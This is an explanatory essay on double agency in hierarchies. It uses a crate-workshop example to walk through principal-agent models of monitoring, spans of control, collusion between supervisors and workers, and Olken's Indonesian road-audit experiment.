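# Double agency in hierarchies: monitoring, misreporting and the limits of control

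## What double agency is and why it differs from ordinary delegation

Double agency is the position of someone in the middle of a hierarchy who answers to a superior and also has power over subordinates. Foremen, head nurses and regional directors hold this position, as does the senior consultant in *Transparency in Hierarchies* (Hofmann, 2023), who works under a managing partner and over several juniors. Economists analyse the position with principal-agent theory. The principal is the person or body at the top who wants the work done, and an agent is anyone who acts for someone else. The theory usually considers one principal and one agent at a time, and *Agency Theory* (Zhang and Papagiannidis, 2025) gives that pair, or the contract between them, as its unit of analysis. Double agency involves two such pairs, and the supervisor belongs to both, as an agent of the principal and as something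 like a principal to the workers below.

### An owner, a foreman and a worker

Consider a small workshop that makes packing crates. The owner spends most of the day with customers. In the evening she can count the crates, and she wants as many as she can get for her money. The worker who nails them together knows how hard he worked and what the timber was like, and he wants decent pay for no more effort than necessary. The foreman supervises him on the workshop floor, so he sees much more than the owner does, though not everything. He gives the worker orders in the morning and the owner a report at night. He wants his salary and a tolerable day, and he probably wants to stay on speaking terms with the worker.

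Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished two things that the owner cannot see. Hidden action is what the agent does, and the standard example is effort. It is a problem only because luck also affects the result. If ten crates always meant a full day's effort, the owner could infer the effort from the count. Hidden information is a fact that the agent has observed and the principal has not, such as the quality of the timber. The owner could watch the worker all day and still not know whether the worker was doing the right thing. Arrow's example is the planned economy, where each factory knows its own capacity and has an incentive to understate it to the planners, because a lower target is easier to meet.

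A worker can earn more by keeping such a fact hidden. Suppose the timber is clean or knotty, about equally often, and the worker sees it before he agrees to the day's work. A crate takes $6 worth of effort in clean timber and $10 in knotty. If the owner wants ten crates whatever the timber, she has to offer $100, since he would turn down anything less on a knotty day. On a clean day, the same ten crates take only $60 worth of effort. She cannot recover the other $40 by asking him about the timber, because a worker who gets $60 for answering "clean" and $100 for answering "knotty" will answer "knotty". The $40 is called a rent, which means pay above the minimum he would accept for the job.

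She can shrink the rent by asking for less on bad days. If she buys only eight crates, for $80, whenever he reports knotty timber, a false report on a clean day leaves him $32 ahead ($80 less $48 of effort). She can then get ten crates and an honest report on clean days for $92, but she loses two crates on every knotty day. Arrow works through the same trade-off for a public utility that cannot tell its heavy users from its light ones, and draws the general lesson that with hidden information, even the best payment scheme usually has to distort what people do in all cases but one. Hidden action creates rents too. If the owner seldom checks, the threat of dismissal works only on a worker whose job pays better than his next one would.

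### The cost of relying on someone else

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) provides the standard way of adding up these losses. It defines an agency relationship as a contract under which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. The agency cost is the sum of three items.

Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's behaviour. Jensen and Meckling count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, as well as observation. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee that he will behave well, or that he will compensate the principal if he doesn't. For example, a foreman might leave a deposit with the owner, which he forfeits if stock goes missing. The residual loss is the value the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve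 her best, after both sides have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile.

Some residual loss is therefore no sign of bad management, since eliminating it would very likely cost the owner more in inspection than the missing crates are worth. Rent fits a little awkwardly into the sum because the worker's $40 is transferred, not wasted. The waste occurs when the owner gives up two crates to reduce the rent.

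Jensen and Meckling analysed only the relationship between shareholders and top managers, but they noted in a footnote that agency costs arise at every level of the firm. A chief executive needs the cooperation of others, such as divisional vice-presidents, and cannot control them perfectly either, so they can use some of the firm's resources for their own ends. Jensen and Meckling did not pursue these lower levels because they are harder to analyse: obligations vary more from job to job, and fewer of them appear in explicit contracts.

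### The name, and another use of it

The management scholars Child and Rodrigues later studied the lower levels under the name "double agency". In *Corporate Governance and New Organizational Forms* (2003), they looked at firms that delegate initiative to their staff or work through partnerships with other firms, and argued that the theory of corporate governance needed to cover double and multiple agency. In *Repairing the Breach of Trust in Corporate Governance* (2004), they extended the claim to all but very small companies. They described one agency relationship between the owners (or other stakeholders) and corporate management, and another between corporate management and the employees who carry out its plans, including middle managers. They complained that writers on governance had largely ignored the second relationship, although a company cannot reach its objectives without it.

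Their main worry about that link was trust. Employees who distrust the company will not reliably do what its managers intend, however well the owners control the managers. Their remedies include giving employees a part in ownership and governance, and having people monitor one another. This account describes the same chain as the economists' but is broader and softer. It also draws the boundaries differently, placing all of top management in the middle and counting the foreman as an employee.

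Research on supply chains has since provided some evidence for the idea. *Sustainability in multi-tier supply chains* (Wilhelm, Blome and colleagues, 2016) presents three in-depth case studies of direct suppliers whose large customers wanted higher environmental and social standards. Such a supplier has to meet the standards in its own plants and also get its own suppliers to meet them. The researchers concluded that the customer needs a separate incentive for each task. Three cases are few, but the reasoning also applies to the workshop, where paying the foreman to be punctual gives him no reason to make sure the worker is punctual too. *Diffusion of digital transformation initiatives in multi-tier supply chains* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), based on five cases and 30 interviews, found that warm, trusting relations between a customer and its direct supplier could slow the spread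 of new technology down the chain when the two did not also share an understanding of what the technology was for.

Health economists use "double agent" in a different sense, to mean one agent with two principals. In *The doctor as double agent* (1991), Blomqvist modelled a doctor who serves both the patient and whoever pays for the treatment. Shortell, Waters and colleagues brought the phrase into the medical press with *Physicians as double agents* (1998). The doctor's loyalties are divided, and the method of payment influences which principal the doctor favours. Fiorentini and Connelly (2025), in *Compliance with clinical guidelines*, summarise Blomqvist's result: doctors paid a fee for each service tend to provide too many services, which suits the patient, while those paid a fixed sum per patient tend to provide too few, which suits the payer.

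The foreman, by contrast, is not the worker's agent, because the worker did not hire him and cannot dismiss him. Authority runs in one line from the owner through the foreman to the worker, and the owner wants to know how much of her intention gets through. One organisation can contain both patterns. A hospital doctor stands between patient and payer, and is also at the bottom of a chain in which the payer contracts with the hospital and the hospital with its doctors. A third phrase, "double-layered agency", has a different meaning. *Putting the Good Back in Good Corporate Governance* (Raelin and Bondy, 2013) uses it for the idea that managers serve shareholders, who in turn serve society, which puts the extra layer above the owners. From here on, "double agency" means a chain of authority like the foreman's.

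### Why have a middle at all?

People in the middle of a hierarchy do three kinds of work, according to *Incentives in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee, 2009), which starts from the business historian Alfred Chandler's description of what executives do. They process information that the firm needs for decisions about production, technology or suppliers. They supervise, which in this literature means producing the information the firm uses to judge and pay other people. They also make decisions on the owner's behalf when they hire, buy, set production and make contracts. Someone who only supervises is in much the same position as an outside consultant, since the owner still makes every contract herself. A supervisor who can also make decisions or contracts for her is a manager.

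Economic theory has difficulty explaining why a principal should let anyone else make decisions, because of a theorem called the revelation principle. By this theorem, the principal can achieve whatever a hierarchy can by having everyone report to her directly and then telling each person what to do, provided that she sets pay so that honesty and obedience are in everyone's interest.

In any hierarchy that has settled into a routine where nobody could do better by changing only his own behaviour, what each person says and does depends on what he knows. The owner could instead ask everyone for the facts directly and promise to issue exactly the orders and pay that the routine would have produced from those facts. Lying to her would then have the same effect as behaving, under the old routine, as though the facts were different. If anyone could gain from that, he would already have been doing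 it. Honest reporting is therefore stable, and the owner gets the old result without a middle level.

Under the theorem, the foreman is still useful because he sees things that the owner does not, and she should still listen to him. But he no longer ranks above the worker. Both report to her, and neither gives the other orders. Honesty still costs her money, because she has to keep paying the worker's information rent unless the foreman can tell her about the timber.

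The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in its background paper for that year's economics prize, credits Allan Gibbard with the first version of the revelation principle in 1973. It describes direct reporting schemes as a tool of calculation: a researcher finds the best such scheme and then translates it back into a more realistic institution. The principle's conditions are the useful part for someone designing a hierarchy. Communication, complicated contracts and the handling of information must cost nothing, the principal must be able to commit in advance to a complete contract, and the agents must not make deals among themselves.

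Real organisations meet none of these conditions. Arrow notes that a contract with many contingencies takes a lot of work to write and understand, and more work when someone has to establish which clause applies. An owner with four hundred workers cannot hear a report from each of them every evening and answer it with instructions. Both problems give her a reason to have a middle level. Deals among the agents account for much of what that level costs her.

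### When the middle and the bottom combine

Suppose the owner of the crate workshop hires the foreman, at a flat salary, to tell her about the timber. If he sees it every day and reports honestly, she can pay $60 on clean days instead of $100. That saves her $20 a day on average, so hiring him is worthwhile at any daily salary below that. Each relationship looks sound when she examines it alone, because the foreman gains nothing by lying and the worker cannot get a lie past him.

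The economist Jean Tirole pointed out in 1986 that this leaves out collusion, an agreement between supervisor and worker to mislead the principal. On a clean day, the foreman's silence is worth $40 to the worker and costs the foreman nothing. If the worker gives him $15 of it, both are better off, but the owner is back to paying $100 plus the foreman's salary, so she would have done better not to hire him. Mookherjee treats the possibility that the two men can act together against her as the real difference between supervising in person and hiring someone to do it.

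A three-level hierarchy is more than two ordinary agency problems stacked together because the supervisor and the worker can collude. If supervisors always reported honestly, as Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz assumed in a 1978 model, the owner could find one good contract and repeat it at every level. But a contract that works for the supervisor and the worker separately may fail if they collude, and the worker can use his rent to pay the supervisor.

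Tirole's model makes collusion easier than it is in practice because it treats the conspirators' bargain as if a court would enforce it. A real foreman who takes the $15 and reports the clean timber anyway has little to fear from contract law. Still, two people who work together every day have other ways to hold each other to a promise, and they can collude without money. A foreman who expects to share a shop floor with someone for ten years may stay quiet to keep the peace.

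Hiring a foreman devoted to the owner may not solve the problem. Vasconcelos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Managing Loyalty in Hierarchical Organisations*, modelled a middle manager who has to both inform headquarters and motivate subordinates, and found that the manager stays effective only when moderately loyal to headquarters.

How far a foreman can mislead the owner also depends on whether he reports hard evidence or soft information. Hard evidence is information that its holder can prove or conceal but cannot invent. An employee claiming expenses, for example, can hide a receipt but cannot easily produce one for a lunch that never took place. Soft information is a claim that nobody can prove, such as "the traffic was terrible", so anybody can make it up. In Tirole's model, the supervisor reports hard evidence. He finds proof that conditions are good, proof that they are bad, or nothing,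 and he can mislead only by saying that he found nothing.

In the workshop, hard evidence might be the grading slip that the timber merchant sends with each load. The foreman can destroy the slip but cannot forge one. If he brings the owner no slip, she cannot tell whether there was one. If she has only his word for the state of the timber, he can lie in either direction. He can report clean timber as knotty as a favour to the worker, or threaten to report knotty timber as clean unless the worker pays him. The worker then needs protection from the foreman as much as the owner does.

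## Choosing how often to inspect and how many levels to have

Even an honest foreman cannot watch everyone at once. An owner who builds a hierarchy has to decide how often inspections happen and how many levels of supervisors to put between herself and the work. Most of the theory on these choices assumes that supervisors report their findings honestly, so it leaves out bribes like the foreman's $15.

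### One owner and one worker

Before the owner of the crate workshop hires the foreman, she cannot infer the worker's effort from the number of crates. A day of real effort costs him c. She visits the workshop floor unannounced with probability p, and if she finds him idle, she withholds the day's wage, w.

A worker who is paid a wage w and does the work gains w − c, where c is the amount of money that would just make up for his effort. If he idles, he keeps the wage unless his employer inspects him, which happens with probability p, so he expects (1 − p)w. He works only if w − c is at least (1 − p)w, which simplifies to w ≥ c/p. The less often she inspects, the more she has to pay him. Mookherjee gives this wage rule as part of a 1994 model by the economist Yingyi Qian.

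Inspecting costs money too. Suppose it would cost her m to inspect him with certainty, so that inspecting with probability p costs mp on average. Her daily bill is then c/p + mp. Raising p saves wages at the rate c/p² and adds inspection costs at the rate m, and the bill is lowest where the two rates are equal, at p = √(c/m). (If m is smaller than c, she should simply watch him all the time.)

With c = $4 and m = $100, she should inspect one day in five. The wage is then $20 and inspection costs $20, for a total of $40. If she puts a window in the office wall and m falls to $25, p doubles to 0.4, and the wage and the inspection cost each fall to $10, for a total of $20.

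Only part of this bill is a real cost. In the expensive case, the $20 of inspection is the value of time the owner could have spent with customers, and $4 of the wage compensates the worker for his effort. The other $16 is rent, which is just a transfer from the owner to the worker. With the window, the real cost is $14 and the rent is $6.

An owner who considers only her own bill will therefore inspect more than is best for the two of them together. If she cut p from 0.2 to 0.1 in the expensive case, the worker would still work and she would save $10 on inspection. But she would have to pay him $40, raising her bill to $50, so she keeps p at 0.2 to hold down his rent.

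A deposit could solve this. If the worker put down $16 each morning and lost it along with his wage when she caught him idling, he would work for $4 at the old inspection rate. But he may not have $16, and he may reasonably fear that an owner who can keep his deposit will falsely accuse him of idling.

The calculation also assumes that the owner is disciplined enough to keep inspecting. At a wage of $20, the worker works every day, so her inspections never catch him shirking, and she will be tempted to stop them. If he suspects that she has stopped, the wage no longer motivates him.

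### What happens when inspection rates change

In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), Daniel Nagin, James Rebitzer and colleagues tested this picture of the worker at a telephone solicitation company's call centres. Employees could gain by falsely claiming successful calls, and the company checked some of the claims. The researchers experimentally varied the rate of monitoring. A significant fraction of employees cheated more when monitoring fell, as the wage rule implies. A substantial proportion did not react, and whether employees reacted was related to how they thought the company treated them in general. An employer with such a workforce pays to inspect many people who would have behaved honestly anyway.

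An experiment in Indonesia changed the inspection rate far more. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes 608 Javanese villages that were each about to surface a dirt road with money from a national programme, typically about $8,800. Elected village teams bought the materials, hired the labour and built the road. The government's audit agency normally audited about 4% of such projects, but Olken arranged for 283 of the villages to be told, after the money was awarded and before construction began, that they were certain to be audited. He randomised by subdistrict because officials in neighbouring villages talk, and a village outside the scheme might have expected the auditors to visit while they were nearby.

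To find out how much money disappeared, Olken estimated what each road had really cost. Engineers dug ten holes in every road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel was in it. Surveyors collected local prices, and villagers reported the wages that the project had paid. Some material is lost even without theft, such as sand that blows off trucks, so the team built four short test roads to measure the normal loss. Missing spending was the gap between the village's accounts and the estimated cost.

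Missing spending on the roads came to 27.7% in the villages without the promised audit and 19.2% in the villages with it. The difference of 8.5 percentage points falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. Including culverts and retaining walls raises it to 9.1 points, which is significant. Olken also compared villages only within the groups he had used for random assignment. On that comparison, the estimate for the roads alone shrinks to 4.8 points and could be due to chance, while the estimate with culverts and walls is almost unchanged at 9.0. He attributes the drop to the loss of 13 of the 50 groups, in which the villages with usable data were either all audited or all unaudited. It seems fairly certain that the audits reduced theft, but less certain by how much.

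The reduction in theft apparently came from the threat of an audit, since Olken found no significant difference between villages that auditors visited both during and after construction and villages that they visited only at the end. Officials also changed what they took. The auditors did not check who got the jobs on the road, and in audited villages more of those jobs went to officials' relatives.

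Even so, missing spending fell by less than a third when the chance of a visit rose about 25-fold. The wage rule helps to explain why, because p in that rule is the chance that shirking costs the worker his wage, and a visit is only the first step towards that. The auditors reported some problem in 90% of the villages, but most problems were procedural, such as a daily ledger out of order (in half of the villages) or missing receipts (in 17%). A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove wrongdoing, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. The main penalty was embarrassment when the auditors read out their findings at an open village meeting. Olken estimates that audits brought missing spending down to about 6% where the village head faced re-election within two years and could lose his post because of the embarrassment.

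The auditors could also have taken bribes, in which case more audits would only have divided the money among more people. Olken found that the auditors' scores for administration correlated with his engineers' figures for missing money, so the auditors were not wholly corrupt.

Olken also tried a cheaper form of inspection. In some villages, his team distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. Attendance rose by about 40%, but total missing spending hardly changed. The invitations did reduce missing wages, probably because villagers cared whether they had received their own pay. They had no effect on missing materials, because that loss was shared by the whole village and no one villager had much reason to check. The official audits cost more, but the 2005 working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption* concluded that they more than paid for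 themselves. The eight-point reduction in missing spending was worth about $700 on a typical grant.

### From inspection rates to spans of control

When the owner hires a foreman to inspect the workers, the inspection rate depends on how many workers the foreman supervises. If the foreman can watch one worker at a time and divides his day equally among s workers, each faces an inspection probability of 1/s. The number s is the foreman's span of control, and the wage each worker needs is s times the cost of effort.

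The arithmetic for one worker also applies to the number of workers per foreman. A foreman who costs $100 a day should have five workers, each of whom costs $20 in wages and $20 in supervision. A foreman who costs $25 should have two or three. Cheaper supervisors should therefore have fewer workers each, which means more levels for a given number of workers.

But the $100 is not fixed, because the foreman can spend the day in the tool shed. The owner has to inspect him too and pay him enough that he minds being caught. Once she has more foremen than she can watch, she needs someone to supervise them. Since the 1960s, economists have studied whether anything eventually stops a hierarchy from growing this way.

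### Williamson's formula for the number of levels

Oliver Williamson proposed an answer in 1967. In his model, every supervisor has the same span, so the firm can grow only by adding levels, and a little of what the owner intends gets lost at each one. He had in mind experiments in which people pass a message along a chain. Everyone is satisfied that he has passed on the essentials, and the message still arrives badly damaged. In the simplest version, as Mookherjee presents it, profit is

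P(as)^(n−1) − w Σ s^(i−1) b^(n−i), with the sum running over i from 1 to n.

The hierarchy has n levels, with the owner at level 1 and the workers at level n. The span of control is s, so there are s^(n−1) workers. P is the price of a unit of output minus the cost of its raw materials. Only a fraction a of output, where a is below 1, remains after each level of management. A worker's wage is w, and each manager earns b times as much as the people one level below, so a foreman earns bw, his boss b²w, and so on.

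The table shows the profit when P = 2.5, s = 5, b = 1.5 and w = 1.

| Levels (n) | Workers | Profit if a = 0.9 | Profit if a = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 25 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 125 | 51 | 15 |
| 5 | 625 | 134 | −75 |
| 6 | 3,125 | 152 | −995 |
| 7 | 15,625 | −1,557 | −7,584 |

If 90% of output survives each level, the most profitable firm has six levels, a workforce of 3,125 and a profit of about 152. If 85% survives, the most profitable firm has four levels, a workforce of 125 and a profit of about 15.

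Falling revenue per worker limits the firm's growth much more than managers' salaries do. Each level has five times as many people as the one above it and pays them only a third less, so most of the wage bill is at the bottom. The total comes to about 1.43 per worker in a large firm, and adding another level barely changes it. Revenue per worker, however, falls by a tenth with each added level. With six levels it is 2.5 × 0.9⁵, or about 1.48, which just covers the wage bill. With seven it is 1.33, and the firm loses money on each worker. If a were exactly 1, revenue per worker would stay at 2.5 and the firm could grow indefinitely.

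Treating n as a continuous number and ignoring a negligible term for pay at the very top, the best number of levels is

n* = 1 + [log(w/P) + log(s/(s − b)) + log(log s / log(as))] / log a.

This gives 5.7 and 3.8 for the two cases. It also shows that a wider span allows a larger firm, as long as a stays the same. In practice, a supervisor with more subordinates presumably controls each less well. Williamson allowed for this in a longer version, where a falls as s rises, and found that larger firms should have more levels and narrower spans. Mookherjee suspects this result depends on the particular curve Williamson chose.

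The model's weakness is that its results depend on a, which Williamson assumed rather than derived. He mentioned opportunism by subordinates and garbled messages as possible sources of the losses, but the formula includes neither. Later economists found it surprisingly difficult to derive the losses from the incentives of the people in the hierarchy.

### Why a hierarchy of inspectors might grow without limit

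*Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (Calvo and Wellisz, 1978) was among the first attempts to analyse these choices. In its model, the people below the owner are identical, dislike work, and choose how much of the week to work. The more time a supervisor has for each subordinate, the more likely he is to find out how much that subordinate worked. If he finds out, the subordinate is paid only for the time worked, and otherwise gets the full wage.

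Suppose a full week of crate-making is worth $100, and an owner supervising alone does best with ten workers. Each gets a tenth of her time, which is enough inspection to keep them working 80% of the week. Each then produces $80 worth of crates and costs her $60 in wages on average, so she makes $200 in total. Taking on more workers herself would not help, because she would have less time to inspect each one and they would work less, so a firm without supervisors has a maximum size.

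Now the owner makes those ten people supervisors, and pays and inspects them as before. They face the same choice as when they made crates, so they still work 80% of the week. Each of them supervises eight workers, who each get a tenth of a week of the supervisor's time. That is as much time as the owner spent on each crate maker, so at the same wage the new workers also work 80% of the week. The firm now has 80 workers, who produce $6,400 worth of crates, and it pays 90 people a total of $5,400. Profit rises from $200 to $1,000.

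If she repeats the step and adds another level, she has 640 workers, 90 supervisors and a profit of $7,400. Each new level raises profit as long as the owner earned more by supervising at the start ($200) than she would have by spending the week nailing crates herself ($100). This holds at every level, so the model sets no limit on the size of the firm.

The supervisors here are no more diligent than Williamson's, and idle for a fifth of the week. The owner compensates by giving each one eight subordinates instead of ten, which requires some extra supervisors at every level but does no harm to the crates. In Williamson's formula, by contrast, the loss at one level multiplies the losses at all the others.

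All of this depends on workers not knowing when they will be inspected. Calvo and Wellisz also considered workers who know exactly when someone is watching them. These people work only while the supervisor is there, so an hour of work takes an hour of supervision. The supervisor's hour takes an hour of his boss's time, and so on up to the owner. However many levels she adds, the workforce can never do more hours of work than she has in her own week. With random inspections, one hour of supervision can keep several people working, because none of them knows who will be inspected.

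Olken's audits had an effect even though they were announced well in advance. Advance warning helps most when idleness leaves no evidence, but an auditor inspects the road and the ledger, which are still there when he arrives.

### Attempts to restore the limit

Qian's 1994 model combines the two approaches. He took the idea of inspection and wages from Calvo and Wellisz, but changed how the firm's revenue is determined. In their model, revenue depends on the number of workers and their effort. Qian also multiplies it by the effort of every level of supervisors above the workers.

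If people can only work fully or not at all, the owner has to get everyone to work fully. The extra multipliers then all equal 1, and the firm can again grow without limit. In Qian's other case, people can choose any degree of effort, but the last bit before full effort is unbearably unpleasant, so everyone holds something back. The multipliers are then all below 1 and their product shrinks towards zero as levels are added, so the firm has a largest profitable size.

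In the workshop with ten supervisors and 80 workers, revenue was $6,400. If the supervisors' 80% effort also multiplies output, revenue falls to $5,120. That no longer covers the $5,400 of wages, so the owner should never have hired the supervisors.

Mookherjee objects that Qian did not explain the multiplication. The model gives a supervisor nothing to do except supervise, so it is unclear why his effort should affect output other than through the people he supervises. Real managers have other tasks, and a regional director who orders the wrong machines reduces the output of everyone below him, however hard they work. But a model that leaves out those tasks cannot show how much output is lost when they are done badly, so Qian's limit, like Williamson's, comes from an assumption about how losses build up.

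However, firm size still has no limit in some models with more realistic supervision. In Datta (1996), nobody can observe the supervisors' own effort, and their superiors judge them by checking the output of the workers under them. Under plausible conditions, the owner can still repeat this arrangement at each level. In Tsumagari (1999), supervisors have overlapping territories, so two of them report on some of the same people and the owner can compare the reports. Such a firm can grow by adding supervisors without adding levels, and it too has no maximum size under reasonable conditions.

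The models may lack dishonest supervisors. Datta sketched an example in which collusion limits the size of a firm that grows upwards, but collusion did not limit Tsumagari's firm, which grows sideways. The models may also lack the garbled messages that inspired Williamson. As of 2009, Mookherjee knew of no paper that had built a formal theory of hierarchy on them. In a more recent model, from Dessein and Holden's *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (2021), everyone enjoys making decisions for its own sake. The designer has a reason to add levels because subordinates decide in their own interest, and a reason to remove levels because superiors hang on to decisions they know little about. Organisations are smaller when the taste for power is stronger.

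### When another supervisor helps

These models assume that a competent person at the top inspects the work. Landa and Le Bihan (2015), in *Oversight and Hierarchies*, drop that assumption. Their principal is something like an electorate, which cannot judge the work or learn to. It sees only whether a policy succeeded and who fired whom, and it can only keep or dismiss the supervisor directly beneath it. Each supervisor can do the same to the person below him. The model has one person at each level, so it does not address spans of control.

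Suppose hard work succeeds 80% of the time in good conditions and 30% in bad ones, while slack work succeeds 24% and 9% of the time. Conditions are good 30% of the time. The worker knows the conditions before he starts, and working hard costs him $56 more than slacking. Without a supervisor, the principal can only keep him after a success and dismiss him after a failure. In bad conditions, hard work raises his chance of keeping the job by 21 percentage points, so the job must be worth about $267 to him before he will work hard.

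A supervisor who could find out how hard the worker tried ought to make it cheaper to motivate him. But investigating takes effort, and the supervisor will do it only if what he learns helps him keep his own job. The principal cannot tell whether he investigated. She can only judge his decision by the result, keeping him if he retained a worker who then succeeded or dismissed one who then failed. The supervisor therefore retains the worker only if he expects him to succeed. In bad conditions even a hard-working worker will probably fail, so the supervisor fires him even after learning that he did his best. The worker foresees this and slacks whenever conditions are bad. Landa and Le Bihan prove that, under a single supervisor, no wages, however high, will get the worker to work hard in both good and bad conditions.

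With two supervisors, the principal can get the lower one to investigate and the worker to try. The principal judges the upper supervisor by whether his decision about the lower one fitted the result, and ignores what the lower one did about the worker. In the example, the upper supervisor keeps the lower one only when he has learned that conditions were good and the worker tried hard. He is much more likely to learn this if the lower supervisor has already found the facts, so the lower one investigates to save his own job. But because the lower supervisor's decision about the worker no longer affects his own future, he is free to keep a worker who tried and fire one who didn't, which makes the worker try.

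Whether the two supervisors are worth the money depends on what investigation costs. Suppose it costs each of them $10. The lower supervisor finds the truth nine times in ten when he investigates. The upper one finds it nine times in ten if the lower one has found it, and one time in ten otherwise. By Landa and Le Bihan's formulas, the jobs then have to be worth $62 to the worker, $46 to the lower supervisor and $68 to the upper one. The total is $176, well below the $267 that the worker's job would have to be worth without supervisors. If investigation costs each supervisor $20, the total is $290 and the principal should do without them.

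The result also has to be hard to predict. If even hard work in good conditions would probably fail, or if slack work in bad conditions would probably succeed, the top supervisor can guess the outcome without investigating. Then no one at any level below him has a reason to find out the facts. For the same reason, supervisors have to decide before the result is known. If they can wait for it, none of them investigates, and they only add expense.

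Having more than two supervisors can make the worker's effort cheaper to obtain, but it cannot produce effort in any situation where two supervisors could not. Adding a supervisor at the top reduces the pay needed by the person two places below him, and total pay falls if the new supervisor investigates cheaply and relies heavily on what his immediate subordinate has found. If the principal pays him too little, the new supervisor does not investigate, and the worker may go back to slacking.

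Having a well-informed supervisor at the top can even hurt. If the upper supervisor in the example could find the truth half the time on his own, the total would rise from $176 to $219, because the lower supervisor could neglect his job and still have a fair chance that his superior would find the facts that save him.

The paper is a draft that lacks some proofs, including the one for the general form of this last result. A more serious weakness is that the argument relies on the lower supervisor's indifference. He rewards hard work because he has nothing to gain by doing otherwise, so a small favour from the worker would change his mind, but Landa and Le Bihan leave collusion out. Their argument is perhaps most convincing as a warning about a single supervisor whose superior judges him only by results.

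### What large firms look like

Data for choosing between these models are hard to find. Canbäck (2004), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Large Corporations*, studied the 784 largest manufacturing firms in the United States in 1998, using sources that included organisation charts, company filings and executives' biographies. He reports that no American business had more than ten levels or more than a million employees. Walmart, then the largest with 910,000 employees, has since passed two million.

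Ten levels is a loose limit, since a firm with ten levels and a span of five would have nearly two million workers at the bottom. In the example for Williamson's formula, the best number of levels is four if a is 0.85, six if a is 0.9 and ten if a is about 0.945. No company can estimate a from its accounts to within a few hundredths, so almost any number of levels found in practice is compatible with the formula.

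Canbäck tested Williamson's later ideas more directly. He looked at four kinds of bureaucratic failure: the effect of specialisation on the atmosphere at work, the insularity of managers, the weak incentives of employment, and the distortion of messages. He found that these failures increase with firm size and that three of the four are associated with poorer performance. The result was inconclusive for the distortion of messages, the loss that Williamson had used to motivate his original formula. Because Canbäck compared firms in a single year, his study cannot rule out this loss, but it does not support the formula's best-known justification.

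Other studies, such as Rajan and Wulf's *The Flattening Firm* (2006), have measured how hierarchies change over time. Mookherjee complains that most of this research has no theoretical framework. The theoretical models mostly include only one manager and one or two workers, so neither the empirical studies nor the models give an owner much help in judging whether her firm has one level too many.

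## Paying a supervisor to report the truth

The foreman who kept quiet about clean timber for $15 was on a flat salary, the obvious way to pay someone whose only job is to report. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), a working paper that came out a year before Tirole's published model, showed when a flat salary works. In the paper, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty. The owner sees only how many pieces she receives. A production engineer inspects a sample and tells her how many pieces in it are faulty. If his salary is the same whatever he tells her, he gains nothing by lying. He also dislikes risk, so a fixed salary is the cheapest way to hire him. The owner can then cut the worker's pay when the count is high, as she would if she had inspected the sample herself.

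This arrangement, like the foreman's, fails once the two men can secretly pay each other. Tying the engineer's pay to his count does not help, because the two will send the owner whichever report earns them the most in total, regardless of what the engineer found. No payment will then get her any information, although a salary was enough to learn everything when the men could not pay each other.

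The example is this bleak because the engineer can forge his count and the owner has nothing to compare it with. If customers later returned the faulty pieces, she could tie the engineer's pay to the returns, which would give him a reason to press the worker to be careful. In Tirole's 1986 model, the supervisor has hard evidence, which he can hide but not forge. This makes it possible for the owner to pay him to report honestly, though doing so is expensive.

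### Productivity, effort and proof

In the 1986 model, as Mookherjee sets it out, the worker's output is the sum of productivity and effort, and the owner sees only that sum. Luck makes productivity high or low, and the worker learns which before he decides how hard to work. In the workshop, clean timber means high productivity and knotty timber means low.

The foreman cannot see effort either, but he sometimes finds proof of the timber's condition, such as the merchant's grading slip. That gives four possible states: knotty or clean timber, each with or without proof. The worker always knows what the foreman has found. The foreman can look for proof without effort or expense.

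The owner promises each man a payment for every combination of report and output. The worker's wage is w, the foreman's pay is s, the worker's effort is e, and his disutility from that effort is c(e). K denotes knotty timber and C clean timber, with a star added when the foreman has proof. The productivity gap between clean and knotty timber is Δ.

Some of the conditions on her contract concern each man alone. Both must expect the job to be at least as good as what they could get elsewhere. And when the timber is clean but the foreman has no proof, the worker must not do better by pretending that it is knotty:

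w(C) − c(e(C)) ≥ w(K) − c(e(K) − Δ)

The right-hand side is what he gets from pretending the timber is knotty. He produces the knotty-day output and collects the knotty-day wage, but needs Δ less effort because the timber is clean.

The other conditions concern the two men as a coalition. Because they can divide their money however they like, only the sum of their payoffs matters. They must not gain by hiding proof of clean timber:

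s(C\*) + w(C\*) − c(e(C\*)) ≥ s(C) + w(C) − c(e(C))

They must not gain by hiding proof of knotty timber:

s(K\*) + w(K\*) − c(e(K\*)) ≥ s(K) + w(K) − c(e(K))

And when the timber is clean and there is no proof to hide, they must not gain by agreeing that the worker will slack and produce the knotty-day output:

s(C) + w(C) − c(e(C)) ≥ s(K) + w(K) − c(e(K) − Δ)

This last condition stops the owner from rewarding the foreman in a way that makes him want the worker to slack.

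### Whose side the supervisor is on

The worker would pay the foreman to hide proof that the timber is clean, because that proof costs him his rent. He wouldn't pay to hide proof that it is knotty, which does him no harm, since the owner can then ask him for a full day's effort and pay him for it. If she has no proof, she suspects that he is slacking in clean timber and offers him a contract meant to discourage slacking.

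So a foreman on a flat salary who is open to bribes acts as the worker's advocate. He shows the owner every slip that excuses a small pile of crates and hides the others. He is still of some use to her, because the excuses he brings are true.

A worker may prefer being monitored by a supervisor to being monitored by the owner. *Incentive Design in Three Level Hierarchies under Moral Hazard* (Açıkgöz, 2018) summarises a 1997 argument by Roland Strausz about an owner who could monitor just as well as a supervisor. If she found evidence that the worker had earned a high wage, she would have an incentive to hide it, and the worker knows this. But she can pay a supervisor to reveal such evidence, which makes her promise to reward good work more credible.

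### What a bribable foreman costs

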